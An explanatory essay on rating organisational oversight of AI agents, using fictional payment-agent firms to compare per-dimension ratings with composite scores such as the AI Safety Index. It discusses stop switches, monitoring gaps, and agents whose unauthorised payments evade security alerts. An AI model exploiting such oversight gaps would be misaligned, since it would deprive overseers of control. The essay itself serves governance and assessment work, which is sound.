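# Rating an organisation's AI oversight design: one overall score or a separate rating for each dimension

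## What an oversight architecture is and what a rating of it claims

An oversight architecture is the arrangement of people, powers, information and technical controls that an organisation uses to supervise its AI systems. It includes the staff who watch a system, the records and alerts they receive, the permissions that let them hold the system back, and the managers they answer to. Law and official guidance have begun to call for such arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the starting points of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to keep people accountable for what their AI agents do.

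A board, customer or regulator may want to know how good an organisation's AI oversight arrangement is, and an assessor can answer with a rating of weak, partial or strong. How useful that rating is depends on what the assessor examined and how several such ratings are combined into one.

### A payment agent and the people around it

Organisation A, a fictional wholesaler, lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can plan several steps and act through other software. This one reads invoices, matches them to orders and instructs the bank. Agents that spend money already exist. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes agents that book flights and renew subscriptions within limits the user set in advance, without anyone reviewing the individual transactions.

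Suppose that one night the agent pays the same invoice twice. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent making such a payment uses a real employee or system login. Security software may well raise no alarm, because the payment looks like an authorised user doing an authorised job. What happens next depends on A's oversight architecture.

A's software logs every transaction with its invoice, and a clerk in accounts reads the log each morning. The clerk cannot stop the agent directly and has to ask the IT department to suspend its login. IT usually gets to such requests on the next working day, but the bank transfer takes seconds. The clerk reports to the finance director, who reads a monthly summary and sets the agent's budget.

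Organisation B, also fictional, runs the same agent with different oversight arrangements. Its log records only the amount and the payee, so a reviewer often has to search for the invoice. A supervisor on duty can freeze the agent at once, but the supervisor works only office hours and the agent also runs at night.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and payments serve as its example at two of them. At the closest level a person directs and approves every step. Further out, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and further still only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the far end the agent works without approval and people may audit its actions afterwards, which is where A stands. The same document lists payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation should consider requiring human approval. (That is the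 January 2026 text. An update of 20 May added case studies and kept the four-part structure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).)

Gaube and colleagues separate the architecture, a static picture of who and what is in place, from the oversight process, the running cycle in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. They also divide the architecture by the kind of intervention. Real-time overseers halt or correct a single output before it does harm. Systemic overseers look at many outputs and have the system redesigned or retrained, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. A has no real-time layer, but its clerk could still do useful systemic work, for example by noticing that duplicates always come from suppliers who resend invoices under a new number.

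One person may hold several of these roles. Several people may also share one role, which can cause trouble. When Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would be lost between two people who were both formally the overseer.

### Control and oversight

This literature uses the word "oversight" broadly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that it can take place during a system's design, while the system runs, or in a later inspection. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think this loose usage is harmful, and they distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during deployment to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, correct them,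 and give people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together supervision. An oversight architecture, in the wide sense of "oversight", includes both.

B's freeze switch is a form of control. A's log, the person who reads it each morning, and the finance director's monthly summary are forms of oversight. A spending cap that the bank's software enforces would also be control, with no person involved at the moment of payment.

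The distinction between control and oversight is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches a system as it runs and steps in, and they say that oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some control. In their example, management may describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as an automated line plus an overseer or as a single system that includes a person, provided the documentation makes clear how the supervision works. The distinction is therefore most useful for asking of each mechanism whether it can prevent the harm or whether somebody will only learn of the harm later.

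An assessor who never asks that question can badly misjudge A. The organisation monitors every payment its agent makes, a named person reviews the payments daily, and a senior manager is accountable. These facts all point towards a rating of "strong", but none of them could stop a payment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A's clerk has epistemic access because she can find out what the agent did, but she lacks the causal power to stop a payment.

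Review after the fact is sometimes enough. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes discover in time to reverse the transaction. A phone call will probably recover A's duplicate payment if it went to a regular supplier, but the same log and clerk achieve very little if it went to a fraudster who has since emptied the account. The value of A's oversight therefore depends on whether somebody can undo a payment, which inspecting the log would not reveal.

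Real payment systems show the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each participant for use in transaction disputes, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the protocol is no help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. According to Mondaq, Visa's rules for agent payments require a provider both to enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated and to preserve the records.

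A January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a rough idea of how common each arrangement is. PYMNTS reports that 11% of respondents said their companies automatically block an agent that exceeds its task, 38% said they hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% said they only record it. These figures deserve some caution because respondents were describing their own companies. Still, all three groups could answer yes to a questionnaire that asked only "do you monitor your agents?"

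The confusion can also make oversight look better than it is at an organisation that has control and little else. A cap of 5,000 euros per payment does not stop an agent from making forty payments of 4,900 euros, and if nobody reviews the payments, nobody will learn that the cap needs changing. Manheim and Homewood stress that this kind of control depends on people having defined the limits correctly in advance, and it weakens when the context changes.

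### Behaviour, policy and architecture

"AI safety rating" can refer to at least three different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

One is the behaviour of the model or agent. IMDA recommends that organisations test an agent before deployment for whether it completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. Suppose the payment agent handles 999 out of 1,000 invoices properly. That is useful to know, but it is equally true at A and B, which run the same agent, and it doesn't show who will notice the invoice it mishandles or what they can do about it.

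Another is the organisation's written policy. A's handbook might forbid the agent to pay any invoice twice while the agent's login permits it. An assessor who read only the handbook would be rating the policy and would miss that gap. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, an article by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and other lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advises companies to distinguish what a system can access from what it is authorised to do, and to back written instructions with permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logging. It also recommends periodically testing agents that have significant authority, under realistic and hostile conditions, to find out whether they respect the restrictions.

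The oversight architecture is the people, powers, information and controls actually arranged around the agent. Published scales do not always separate it from policy. Manheim and Homewood propose a five-level maturity model for AI supervision, adapted from one part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model, and the description of every level depends partly on what the team has made public. Two companies with identical controls could therefore land on different levels because only one publishes its documentation. They argue that without public or externally reviewed documentation, outsiders cannot tell a real safeguard from "safety-washing". But a level on their scale still reflects disclosure as well as supervision, so a reader who wants to know whether anyone can stop the agent has to examine what the level is based on.

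### Adequate on paper, effective in use

An assessor rating an AI oversight architecture has to decide whether to make a claim about its design adequacy or its operating effectiveness. Financial auditors have long separated the two. The relevant American standard is *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test its operation, the auditor asks whether it is working as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

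Reports on service companies are divided into two types in the same way. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains that a Type 1 report examines the design of controls at a single point in time, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, typically six to twelve months. In one Type 2 example from the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditors sample employees who left during the period and check that the company revoked their access.

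B's freeze switch is adequately designed, at least for office hours, if pressing it would cut off the agent's login before the next payment. Its operating effectiveness depends on whether supervisors pressed it when they should have in the past six months, whether the agent stopped, and whether the new supervisor, hired in spring, ever received permission to use it. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, also covers implementation, the step between design and operation. A switch that was designed but never installed fails at that step.

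The two claims need different evidence. PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. It says that asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a shorter one. According to the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. A single failed freeze would therefore give an assessor much more evidence about B than a single successful one.

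The auditors' method is harder to apply to AI. Many accounting controls run every day and leave hundreds of instances to sample, but an emergency stop may go unused for a year. The assessor then has to stage a drill or admit that nobody knows whether the stop works in practice. A sound design can also become outdated even if none of its components change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan requires a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, which fails once the service starts carrying children alone.

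Well-designed controls sometimes fail in use, so a rating of "strong" is ambiguous unless it is labelled as covering design or use. A complete rating might read: "Organisation B, authority to stop the payment agent: partial, on design only, from an inspection of login settings in September." The phrase about login settings gives the evidence grade, which is the kind of evidence the rating is based on (a statement, a document, an inspection or a test).

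### The vocabulary of scoring

A dimension is one property that the architecture needs, such as the authority to stop a system. An assessor might use six dimensions and rate each one separately. A rating is the verdict on one dimension, and an anchor is the written description of what an organisation must show to earn that rating.

A dimension profile is a list of ratings, one for each dimension, with no total. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies ratings of this kind to existing AI governance arrangements. It uses the same six questions to assess each arrangement, on topics including accountability and institutional resilience, and rates every answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. A composite score is one number or grade computed from the ratings of several dimensions, using a formula called the aggregation rule.

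This example uses only two dimensions, records and authority to stop the agent, and counts weak as 0, partial as 1 and strong as 2. A is strong on records and weak on authority. B is partial on both.

| | Records | Authority to stop | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Organisation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two organisations tie under the average because A's excellent records make up for its missing power to stop. An aggregation rule allows compensation when a high rating on one dimension can offset a low one on another. The minimum allows no compensation, so it puts A below B. Floor rules allow some compensation. They use the average unless a named dimension falls below a set level, in which case they limit or fail the overall result.

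People who rate oversight disagree about which of these results to report. Supporters of one overall score want to combine the ratings into a single number or grade in which strengths can offset weaknesses. Supporters of separate ratings want the assessor to publish the dimension profile without a total. Supporters of a limited score want an overall result that is capped by the weakest dimension.

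## Choosing the dimensions and telling weak, partial and strong apart

An average, a profile and a capped score all start from ratings of individual dimensions. An assessor sets the scope, chooses the dimensions, writes an anchor for each rating, gathers evidence and then rates each dimension. Writing the anchors before visiting the organisation helps, because an assessor who has already formed an impression can easily write anchors that confirm it.

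The choice of which documents to rate can decide the result. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, had three AI models rate 34 public files named AGENTS.md, in which software developers set out how AI coding agents should behave in their projects. Some of these files contain little except a pointer to another file. They scored zero when the models rated them alone, and between 2.0 and 3.5 out of 5 when the models rated the documents they pointed to. One file pointed to a document that did not exist.

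For A and B, the scope is every AI agent that can move the organisation's money, plus the people who supervise those agents. It excludes the banks' fraud checks, which neither organisation controls. If another assessor included those checks, A would probably look somewhat better.

### The Dagstuhl template

The documentation template that Gaube and colleagues tried on a hiring system lists many things for an assessor to look at. It came out of a meeting on human oversight of AI in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computing seminars, attended by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy.

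The template treats the task and its oversight separately. For the task, the user describes its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who work with the system, and the organisation around them. For the oversight, the user describes its purpose, the warning tools and how they can fail, the overseers' skills, authority, duties and intentions, and organisational matters such as escalation pathways and staff shortages. The user then sets out how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight have separate entries where relevant. If A filled in the template, the entry for the clerk's authority would show the problem, because it would read "may ask IT to suspend the agent's login".

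Gaube and colleagues applied the template to four cases: software that scores recorded job interviews, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery, and AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. Intervention means something different in each. A person with diabetes can suspend the automation and dose by hand. Air traffic controllers can override or switch off a faulty prediction tool, but they cannot pause the aircraft, so many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land everyone safely. An anchor such as "the overseer can halt the system at once" would therefore make little sense for air traffic control, although it would suit automated insulin delivery.

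The template has no rating scale. Gaube and colleagues suggest that auditors use it to assess whether an arrangement is coherent, effective and feasible, but they set no threshold for any of the three. They also call the items under each heading illustrative examples, which users may change or leave out, and they deliberately kept the differences in how their own teams filled in the four cases. This flexibility suits documentation, but an assessor cannot compare two organisations that left out different items. Anyone who wants to rate with the template therefore has to settle on one list of items for every organisation first.

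### The conditions behind it

The seminar's participants built on earlier work about what makes oversight effective, above all the four conditions for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive these conditions from what they take to be the purpose of oversight, reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), she can choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to do so (fitting intentions).

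Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require something like the first three of these. Sterz and colleagues therefore conclude that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions. On this view, if A blamed its clerk for failing to stop the duplicate payment, it would be wrong about both her responsibility and its own design.

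Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for the setting, but they leave open how much is enough. An anchor has to specify this for one property in one setting, so anchors that suit a payment agent may not suit a head scanner.

Conditions like these are a better starting point for dimensions than a list copied from a law. Sterz and colleagues examined Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, in the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, and found that it mixes very concrete items with vague ones. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and must also "properly understand" its capacities and limitations. An assessor could quickly check that the button works, but whether the overseer properly understands the system is much more open to dispute. The list also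 covers interpreting a system's output but not its input, a gap that is easier to notice if you start from what an overseer needs to know.

### Six example dimensions

The six dimensions below are an illustrative list made for rating A and B. No law or standard prescribes this list, although each dimension has a basis in published work. The anchors describe only the design, and an assessor would write the evidence grade next to each rating.

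| Dimension | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nobody has a full list of the agents in scope, or most of them have no overseer | A full list exists, but some agents or kinds of action have no overseer | Every agent and kind of action on a current list has a named overseer |
| Visibility | Overseers see only totals or summaries | Overseers see each action but have to search elsewhere for what they need to judge it | Overseers see each action together with what they need to judge it |
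| Authority to intervene | Overseers can only ask someone else to act | Overseers can stop some actions alone, or all of them with quick consent from someone on duty | The overseer on duty can stop the agent alone whenever it runs |
| Timeliness | Overseers usually learn of a problem after the harm is permanent | Overseers learn in time to prevent or undo some serious harms | Overseers learn in time to prevent or undo every serious harm the organisation has identified |
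| Independence | Overseers answer to people who gain from the agent's output, and nobody else reviews their decisions | Overseers have a conflicting role, but someone without a stake reviews their decisions | Overseers and their managers have no stake in the agent's output |
| Escalation | Overseers have no agreed route for problems they cannot solve | A route exists but lacks a named recipient, a deadline or a deputy | A named person must answer by a deadline, and overseers have a way round anyone who does not |

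Coverage and visibility come from epistemic access, authority comes from causal power, and timeliness draws on both conditions. Independence is a proxy for fitting intentions. Escalation is included because the four conditions describe one person, while Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations often spread oversight over several people and teams. Self-control has no dimension of its own. This is a gap, because someone watching a quiet screen alone at three in the morning may well stop paying attention without any of the six ratings dropping. An assessor of a control room should probably add a dimension for workload and staffing.

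Each dimension produces cases that the anchors do not settle neatly.

To rate coverage, an assessor first lists what the oversight has to cover. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), an instrument for scoring how companies govern AI agents, starts with a list of the agents, the multi-agent workflows and the teams of people who supervise them. Coverage is harder to count when people review only some of the outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe support tools that select which outputs a person reviews, such as a hiring tool that sets aside evaluations it classifies as obviously fair. This gives the reviewer more time for doubtful cases, but the reviewer never sees an unfair evaluation that the tool has wrongly classified as fair. Coverage in this case is strong only if someone also checks a random sample of what the tool set aside. Otherwise it is partial, however many outputs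 pass through the tool.

Visibility can fail because there is too much information or too little. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether information is available, whether overseers can detect what matters in it, and whether they interpret it correctly. In their head-scan case, frequent false alarms can tire radiologists until they stop taking alerts seriously. A log with 10,000 complete entries a day and nothing highlighted rates partial, because the overseer still has to search it. A strong rating does not require complete knowledge. Sterz and colleagues consider epistemic access sufficient when an overseer knows enough to achieve her objectives.

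Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Suppose the stop button works, but the overseer needs a manager's consent to use it. If the manager is on duty whenever the agent runs and normally answers within minutes, the button has a real effect and authority is partial. If the manager goes home at six while the agent works through the night, or refuses nearly every request, authority is weak. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment built around a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. This finding is about feelings rather than performance, so it only hints that authority in name alone could make people worse overseers.

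An overseer may also be able to intervene but be afraid to do so. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, as a real one. The assessor can therefore still rate her authority as strong, and should look for the source of her fear when rating her independence.

Timeliness is measured from when the agent acts to when an overseer learns of the problem. An insulin pump, for example, adjusts the background dose while its user sleeps, and it can predict a dangerous fall in blood sugar and sound an alarm that grows louder. Even if the alarm sounds early, it may be too late by the time somebody is awake and understands it, and that later moment is the one that counts. Gaube and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the risks. A user who lives alone and sleeps heavily has partial timeliness, and a parent with a second receiver might make it strong.

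Independence is hard to judge from an organisation chart. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for an unfair evaluation is to invite people who appear less suitable. The hiring case from Dagstuhl is similar, because the hiring manager is the real-time overseer and is also responsible for filling the job quickly. Independence in that case rates partial because separate compliance officers review the reported problems and can stop the software. The diabetic who oversees her own pump also has two roles, but this does not count against her because she has every reason to want the pump to be safe. Neither case shows what an overseer privately wants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* says that designers may be unable to prevent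 ineffective oversight by people with bad intentions, and suggests that motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

The Dagstuhl template includes "escalation pathways", and Telukunta and colleagues add an urgent alert that skips every level of management to reach the accountable executive. They take the idea from the management theorist Stafford Beer, and they argue that bad news gets softened as it passes up a hierarchy. If an organisation sends every urgent alert to five managers at once, each can assume that another is dealing with it, so the rating for escalation is partial until one of them has the duty to answer.

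### Two ways to anchor a rating

In Zietsman's study of AGENTS.md files, the rater reads a whole file and judges it holistically, giving it 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (present) on each of five principles. The principles are a definition of success, criteria for judging quality, limits on scope, rules for different kinds of data, and a check before the agent returns its work. A principle is present if two independent agents would agree on what the file requires, and partial if a reasonable agent could infer the intention but could also read it differently.

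This method relies heavily on examples. For scope, Zietsman gives 0 to an instruction to help the team improve code quality and 0.5 to an instruction to review the changed files in a proposed update. To get the full mark, a file must also list what the agent must leave alone and explain what the agent should do if asked to approve the update.

The files did poorly on the whole, averaging 2.81 out of 5, and no file earned full marks from all three models. Rules for different kinds of data had the lowest average, 0.34, and the final check had the highest, 0.70. Zietsman reports that 37% of the ratings indicated a structurally incomplete file, but that share is only a rough guide because it uses a cut-off of 2.5, while the paper's method section sets it at 3.0. The highest-scoring file was Zietsman's own, as the paper discloses.

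Zietsman chose the method because it is fast, needs no calibration of smaller parts, and lets a rater judge what a sentence means in context. However, the scores depend heavily on the rater, and the three models differed widely in how much credit they gave to partial compliance. Zietsman concedes that the scale measures only presence, so a file still earns the full mark if its limits are wrong, or were right two years ago but no longer are.

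CASE replaces most of this judgement with counting. Telukunta and colleagues divide the governance of agents into four layers (the single agent, groups of agents, the people who supervise them, and the operation of the whole fleet) and list eight to ten kinds of mechanism for each. Assessors count how many of these kinds the organisation has documents for, and place each layer in one of five bands.

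| Score | Share of the layer's mechanisms | Where they operate | What else the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | None with documents | – | – |
| 0.25 | At least a quarter | Some agents in live use | Documents |
| 0.50 | At least half | All agents on which critical work depends | Documents, measured coverage and a record of known gaps |
| 0.75 | All | The whole fleet | The same, and a drill at least once a year for anything that people can rehearse |
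| 1.00 | All | The whole fleet | The same, with measurements of how well the mechanisms work and a fresh certification after every material change |

Assessors may give scores between the bands. Two assessors score each layer independently, record which mechanisms they counted, and review the evidence together if they differ by more than one band. Interviews may help them find documents, but a capability without documents counts as absent. A formula then combines the four layer scores into an index.

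The supervision layer has nine kinds of mechanism, including approval gates for actions with serious consequences, alerts that bypass the hierarchy, and override rights and kill switches that staff test in timed drills every quarter. Telukunta and colleagues justify the drills by their own experience of running agent platforms, where override paths and rollbacks stayed useful only if people exercised them. This claim rests on practitioners' reports about their own systems, but it is plausible, and few holistic scales have a place for it.

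Counting mechanisms makes two assessments easier to compare, because each includes a list that another assessor can check. It also makes generous ratings harder to defend, because the assessor has to name each mechanism and provide its documentation.

One drawback of the method is that scores below 0.75 depend on how many of a layer's mechanisms an organisation has, not which ones. It needs five of the nine supervision mechanisms to reach 0.50, and the four it lacks may include the kill switch. Something very like A could therefore earn the middle band for human supervision even though nobody supervising the agent can stop it. A holistic rater who knew that payments leave within seconds would be unlikely to overlook this.

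The documentary rule also penalises organisations that write little down. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 company deployments from public material such as case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements, and all 35 were in the lowest of five maturity levels. The average score for human supervision was 0.23. Companies rarely publish details of their kill switches, so these results may reflect publicity as much as oversight, and Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their coding measures what companies disclose. An assessor with access to internal files would have less of this problem, but a small firm where the owner sits next to the agent's supervisor might still score close to zero if it keeps few records.

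The anchors for the six dimensions combine both methods. They include facts that an assessor can check, such as whether the overseer can stop the agent when acting alone, but the assessor must still judge which harms are serious or what information an overseer needs. That seems a fair compromise for rating one organisation, though the countable version is probably the only practical one for ranking 500 suppliers.

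### When one fact counts twice

An assessor could mark A down on authority, because the clerk has to ask IT to stop the agent, and again on timeliness, because IT takes until the next working day. Both marks would describe the same failure, that money keeps going out while the clerk waits. A careful reader might notice the repetition in a profile, but in a total the waiting time would count twice as much as intended.

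The definition of timeliness avoids this by counting only the time until the overseer learns of the problem. Any later delay counts towards authority. An assessor can check that the two dimensions are separate by imagining a fix to one of them. If A gave the clerk a working freeze button, authority would rise from weak to strong, but timeliness would not change because the clerk would still read the log only in the morning. If timeliness instead covered the time until the agent stopped, the button could raise both ratings.

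A similar rule applies to B's log. A reviewer who has to look up the invoice loses time, so the search could count against both visibility and timeliness. The assessor should count it under only one. Here it counts under visibility, because searching is part of working out whether a payment is wrong. Timeliness covers how soon the payment reaches a person.

Some facts should count toward the ratings of two dimensions. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and show which of the four conditions each one usually affects. Training can improve all four, and time pressure can reduce both what an overseer knows and what she is able to do. If an overseer's only manager also runs the agent, she may hesitate to report a problem, which is a failure of independence, and the manager may fail to pass her report on, which is a failure of escalation. A direct line to the board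 would fix the escalation problem but might leave her just as afraid of her manager. This arrangement should count toward both ratings because the organisation has two problems to fix.

If an assessor cannot think of any organisation that would be strong on one dimension and weak on another, the two dimensions probably measure the same thing and should be merged.

### The profiles of A and B

Rating six dimensions requires a fuller description of both organisations. B has since added evening and night shifts, so a supervisor who can freeze the agent is now on duty whenever it runs. This raises B's authority rating from partial to strong.

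| Dimension | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong | Partial |
| Visibility | Strong | Partial |
| Authority to intervene | Weak | Strong |
| Timeliness | Partial | Strong |
| Independence | Strong | Strong |
| Escalation | Strong | Partial |

Organisation A keeps good records, including a current list of the two agents that can move money, one for suppliers and one for travel expenses. The clerk reviews both, using a log that shows each payment next to its invoice and the matching order. The purchasing department runs the agents and takes the credit for any savings. The clerk works for the finance director, who sets a spending limit but gains nothing when the agents pay more or faster. If the clerk finds a problem, the finance director or a named deputy has to respond within an hour, and if neither does, the clerk can go to the managing director.

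None of these people can stop an agent. IT suspends logins through an outside contractor, whose contract promises action by the next working day, and even the finance director has to wait. A can therefore learn of a problem at nine and have the right people discussing it by ten, while the agent keeps making payments until the following day.

B's paperwork is worse, but its controls for stopping payments are better. Its supplier agent now releases payments in batches every half hour, and the supervisor looks at each batch before it goes out. She can freeze the agent without asking anyone, and she reports to the head of risk, who has no targets for the speed or cost of payments. However, she sees only the amount and the payee, so she will notice two identical payments to one supplier but may miss a plausible payment against a forged invoice unless she looks up the invoice. B also has a second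 agent that refunds customers. It is on the company's list, but nobody oversees it. If the supervisor cannot solve a problem, she can phone the finance manager, but there is no deputy to call and no deadline for an answer.

A's rating for timeliness is the most open to dispute. The clerk's morning check comes in time to recover some payments, but probably not one made to a fraudster, so it fits the anchor for partial. An assessor who considered fraud the only serious harm in scope would have to rate it weak.

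## The case for one overall score

Suppose an insurer offers to cover both wholesalers against losses from their payment agents. It can study all twelve ratings, but it has to quote each company one premium. A buyer has to decide whether to sign with a supplier, and a board has to decide whether to approve the oversight budget. Each of these decisions requires someone to weigh the dimensions against each other. Supporters of a composite score would rather have specialists do it once, with a formula that anyone can check.

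Supporters of a single score also doubt that withholding a total stops people from forming one. Two directors might read the profiles of organisations A and B and reach different conclusions. One prefers A because it has four strong ratings to B's three. The other prefers B because it has no weak ratings, while A has one. Both have informally aggregated the ratings, and they may struggle to work out why they disagree. If the score came from a published formula, they could at least debate how it weighs the ratings.

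A total also makes some tasks practical. A company with 500 suppliers is unlikely to read 3,000 ratings with equal care, but it can sort 500 scores and then study the profiles of the suppliers near the cut-off. It can also write a minimum score into its contracts and check a year later whether a supplier has improved. People who don't know what an escalation route is still know roughly what a C+ means. The assessor can print the six ratings underneath the total, so a reader who cares about only one of them can still find it.

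### Building a composite

Statisticians have long built scores of this kind for countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2008) is a guide to building scores that compare and rank countries in areas such as innovation and sustainable development. The basic method has four steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

The builder first chooses the indicators, the things to observe and rate. For A and B, these are the six dimensions. Anything the builder leaves out, such as the overseers' workload here, has a weight of zero.

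The next step is to put the indicators on one scale. The assessor scores weak as 0, partial as 0.5 and strong as 1, which is simpler than building a country index that may have to combine euros, years and percentages. (The earlier two-dimension example used 0, 1 and 2, which gives the same order.) This scale assumes that moving from weak to partial is worth as much as moving from partial to strong. That is doubtful for authority to intervene, since most of the benefit may come from giving overseers any working way to stop the agent.

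The builder then assigns a weight to each dimension. Choosing equal weights is still a judgement, because it means counting a good escalation route as exactly as important as the power to stop a payment.

Finally, an aggregation rule combines the numbers. The most familiar is the weighted average, which multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. With equal weights, this is the plain average.

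| Dimension | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visibility | 1 | 0.5 |
| Authority to intervene | 0 | 1 |
| Timeliness | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independence | 1 | 1 |
| Escalation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two companies tie, despite A's weak rating for authority, because each is three half-steps short of full marks. A critic will take the tie as proof that the average is useless, and a supporter can answer that it is accurate as far as it goes. Anyone who finds the result absurd probably thinks authority deserves more weight, and can say how much more. Doubling its weight puts B ahead by 0.79 to 0.64. Other weights would give other gaps, but the disagreement is now about one visible number, the weight given to authority.

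The score is also useful for tracking changes. A's average would rise from 0.75 to 0.92 if it gave its clerk a working freeze button. B's would rise to 0.83 if it appointed an overseer for its refund agent and so covered everything on its list. A board could use the change in score to judge whether last year's spending had achieved anything, provided the assessor had kept the dimensions, anchors and weights the same.

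### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known attempt to give AI companies one overall grade for safety. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth and the newest on the institute's index page. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

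The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and press reports. They also sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then reviewed the evidence. Each graded only the domains within their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The grading sheets described absolute standards, so the experts did not rank the companies against each other. But the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, and each expert decided which mattered most. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

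| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
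| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall column does much of what supporters promise. Readers can quickly see that three companies are well ahead of the rest and that none of them is doing well. They can also compare results over time. Since the Winter 2025 edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of that movement may come from changes to the index itself. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, which xAI failed.

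A simple ranking is also easy to report, though reporters can still get it wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a news agency story, gave most of its opening to the grades and placings. Further down, it swapped two companies' places, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. A table of 54 domain grades would probably not have been reported more accurately.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. In its tables, the institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C, apparently because it rounds down and the score is 0.02 short of a C+. Elsewhere in the same document it gives OpenAI a C+, so a buyer who required that grade would accept or reject the company depending on which of the two they used.

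Supporters of composites care most that readers can inspect the weights, and the index is weaker on this point. Readers can see that the six domains count equally, but within each domain seven experts apply their own private weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders cannot tell how much whistleblower protection contributed to Anthropic's B for governance. This discretion is defensible, because an expert can recognise that a missing document matters a great deal at one company and hardly at all at another, but the institute acknowledges that it is in tension with consistency. The experts have still formed private totals much as the two directors did, although they know far more and have explained some of their reasons.

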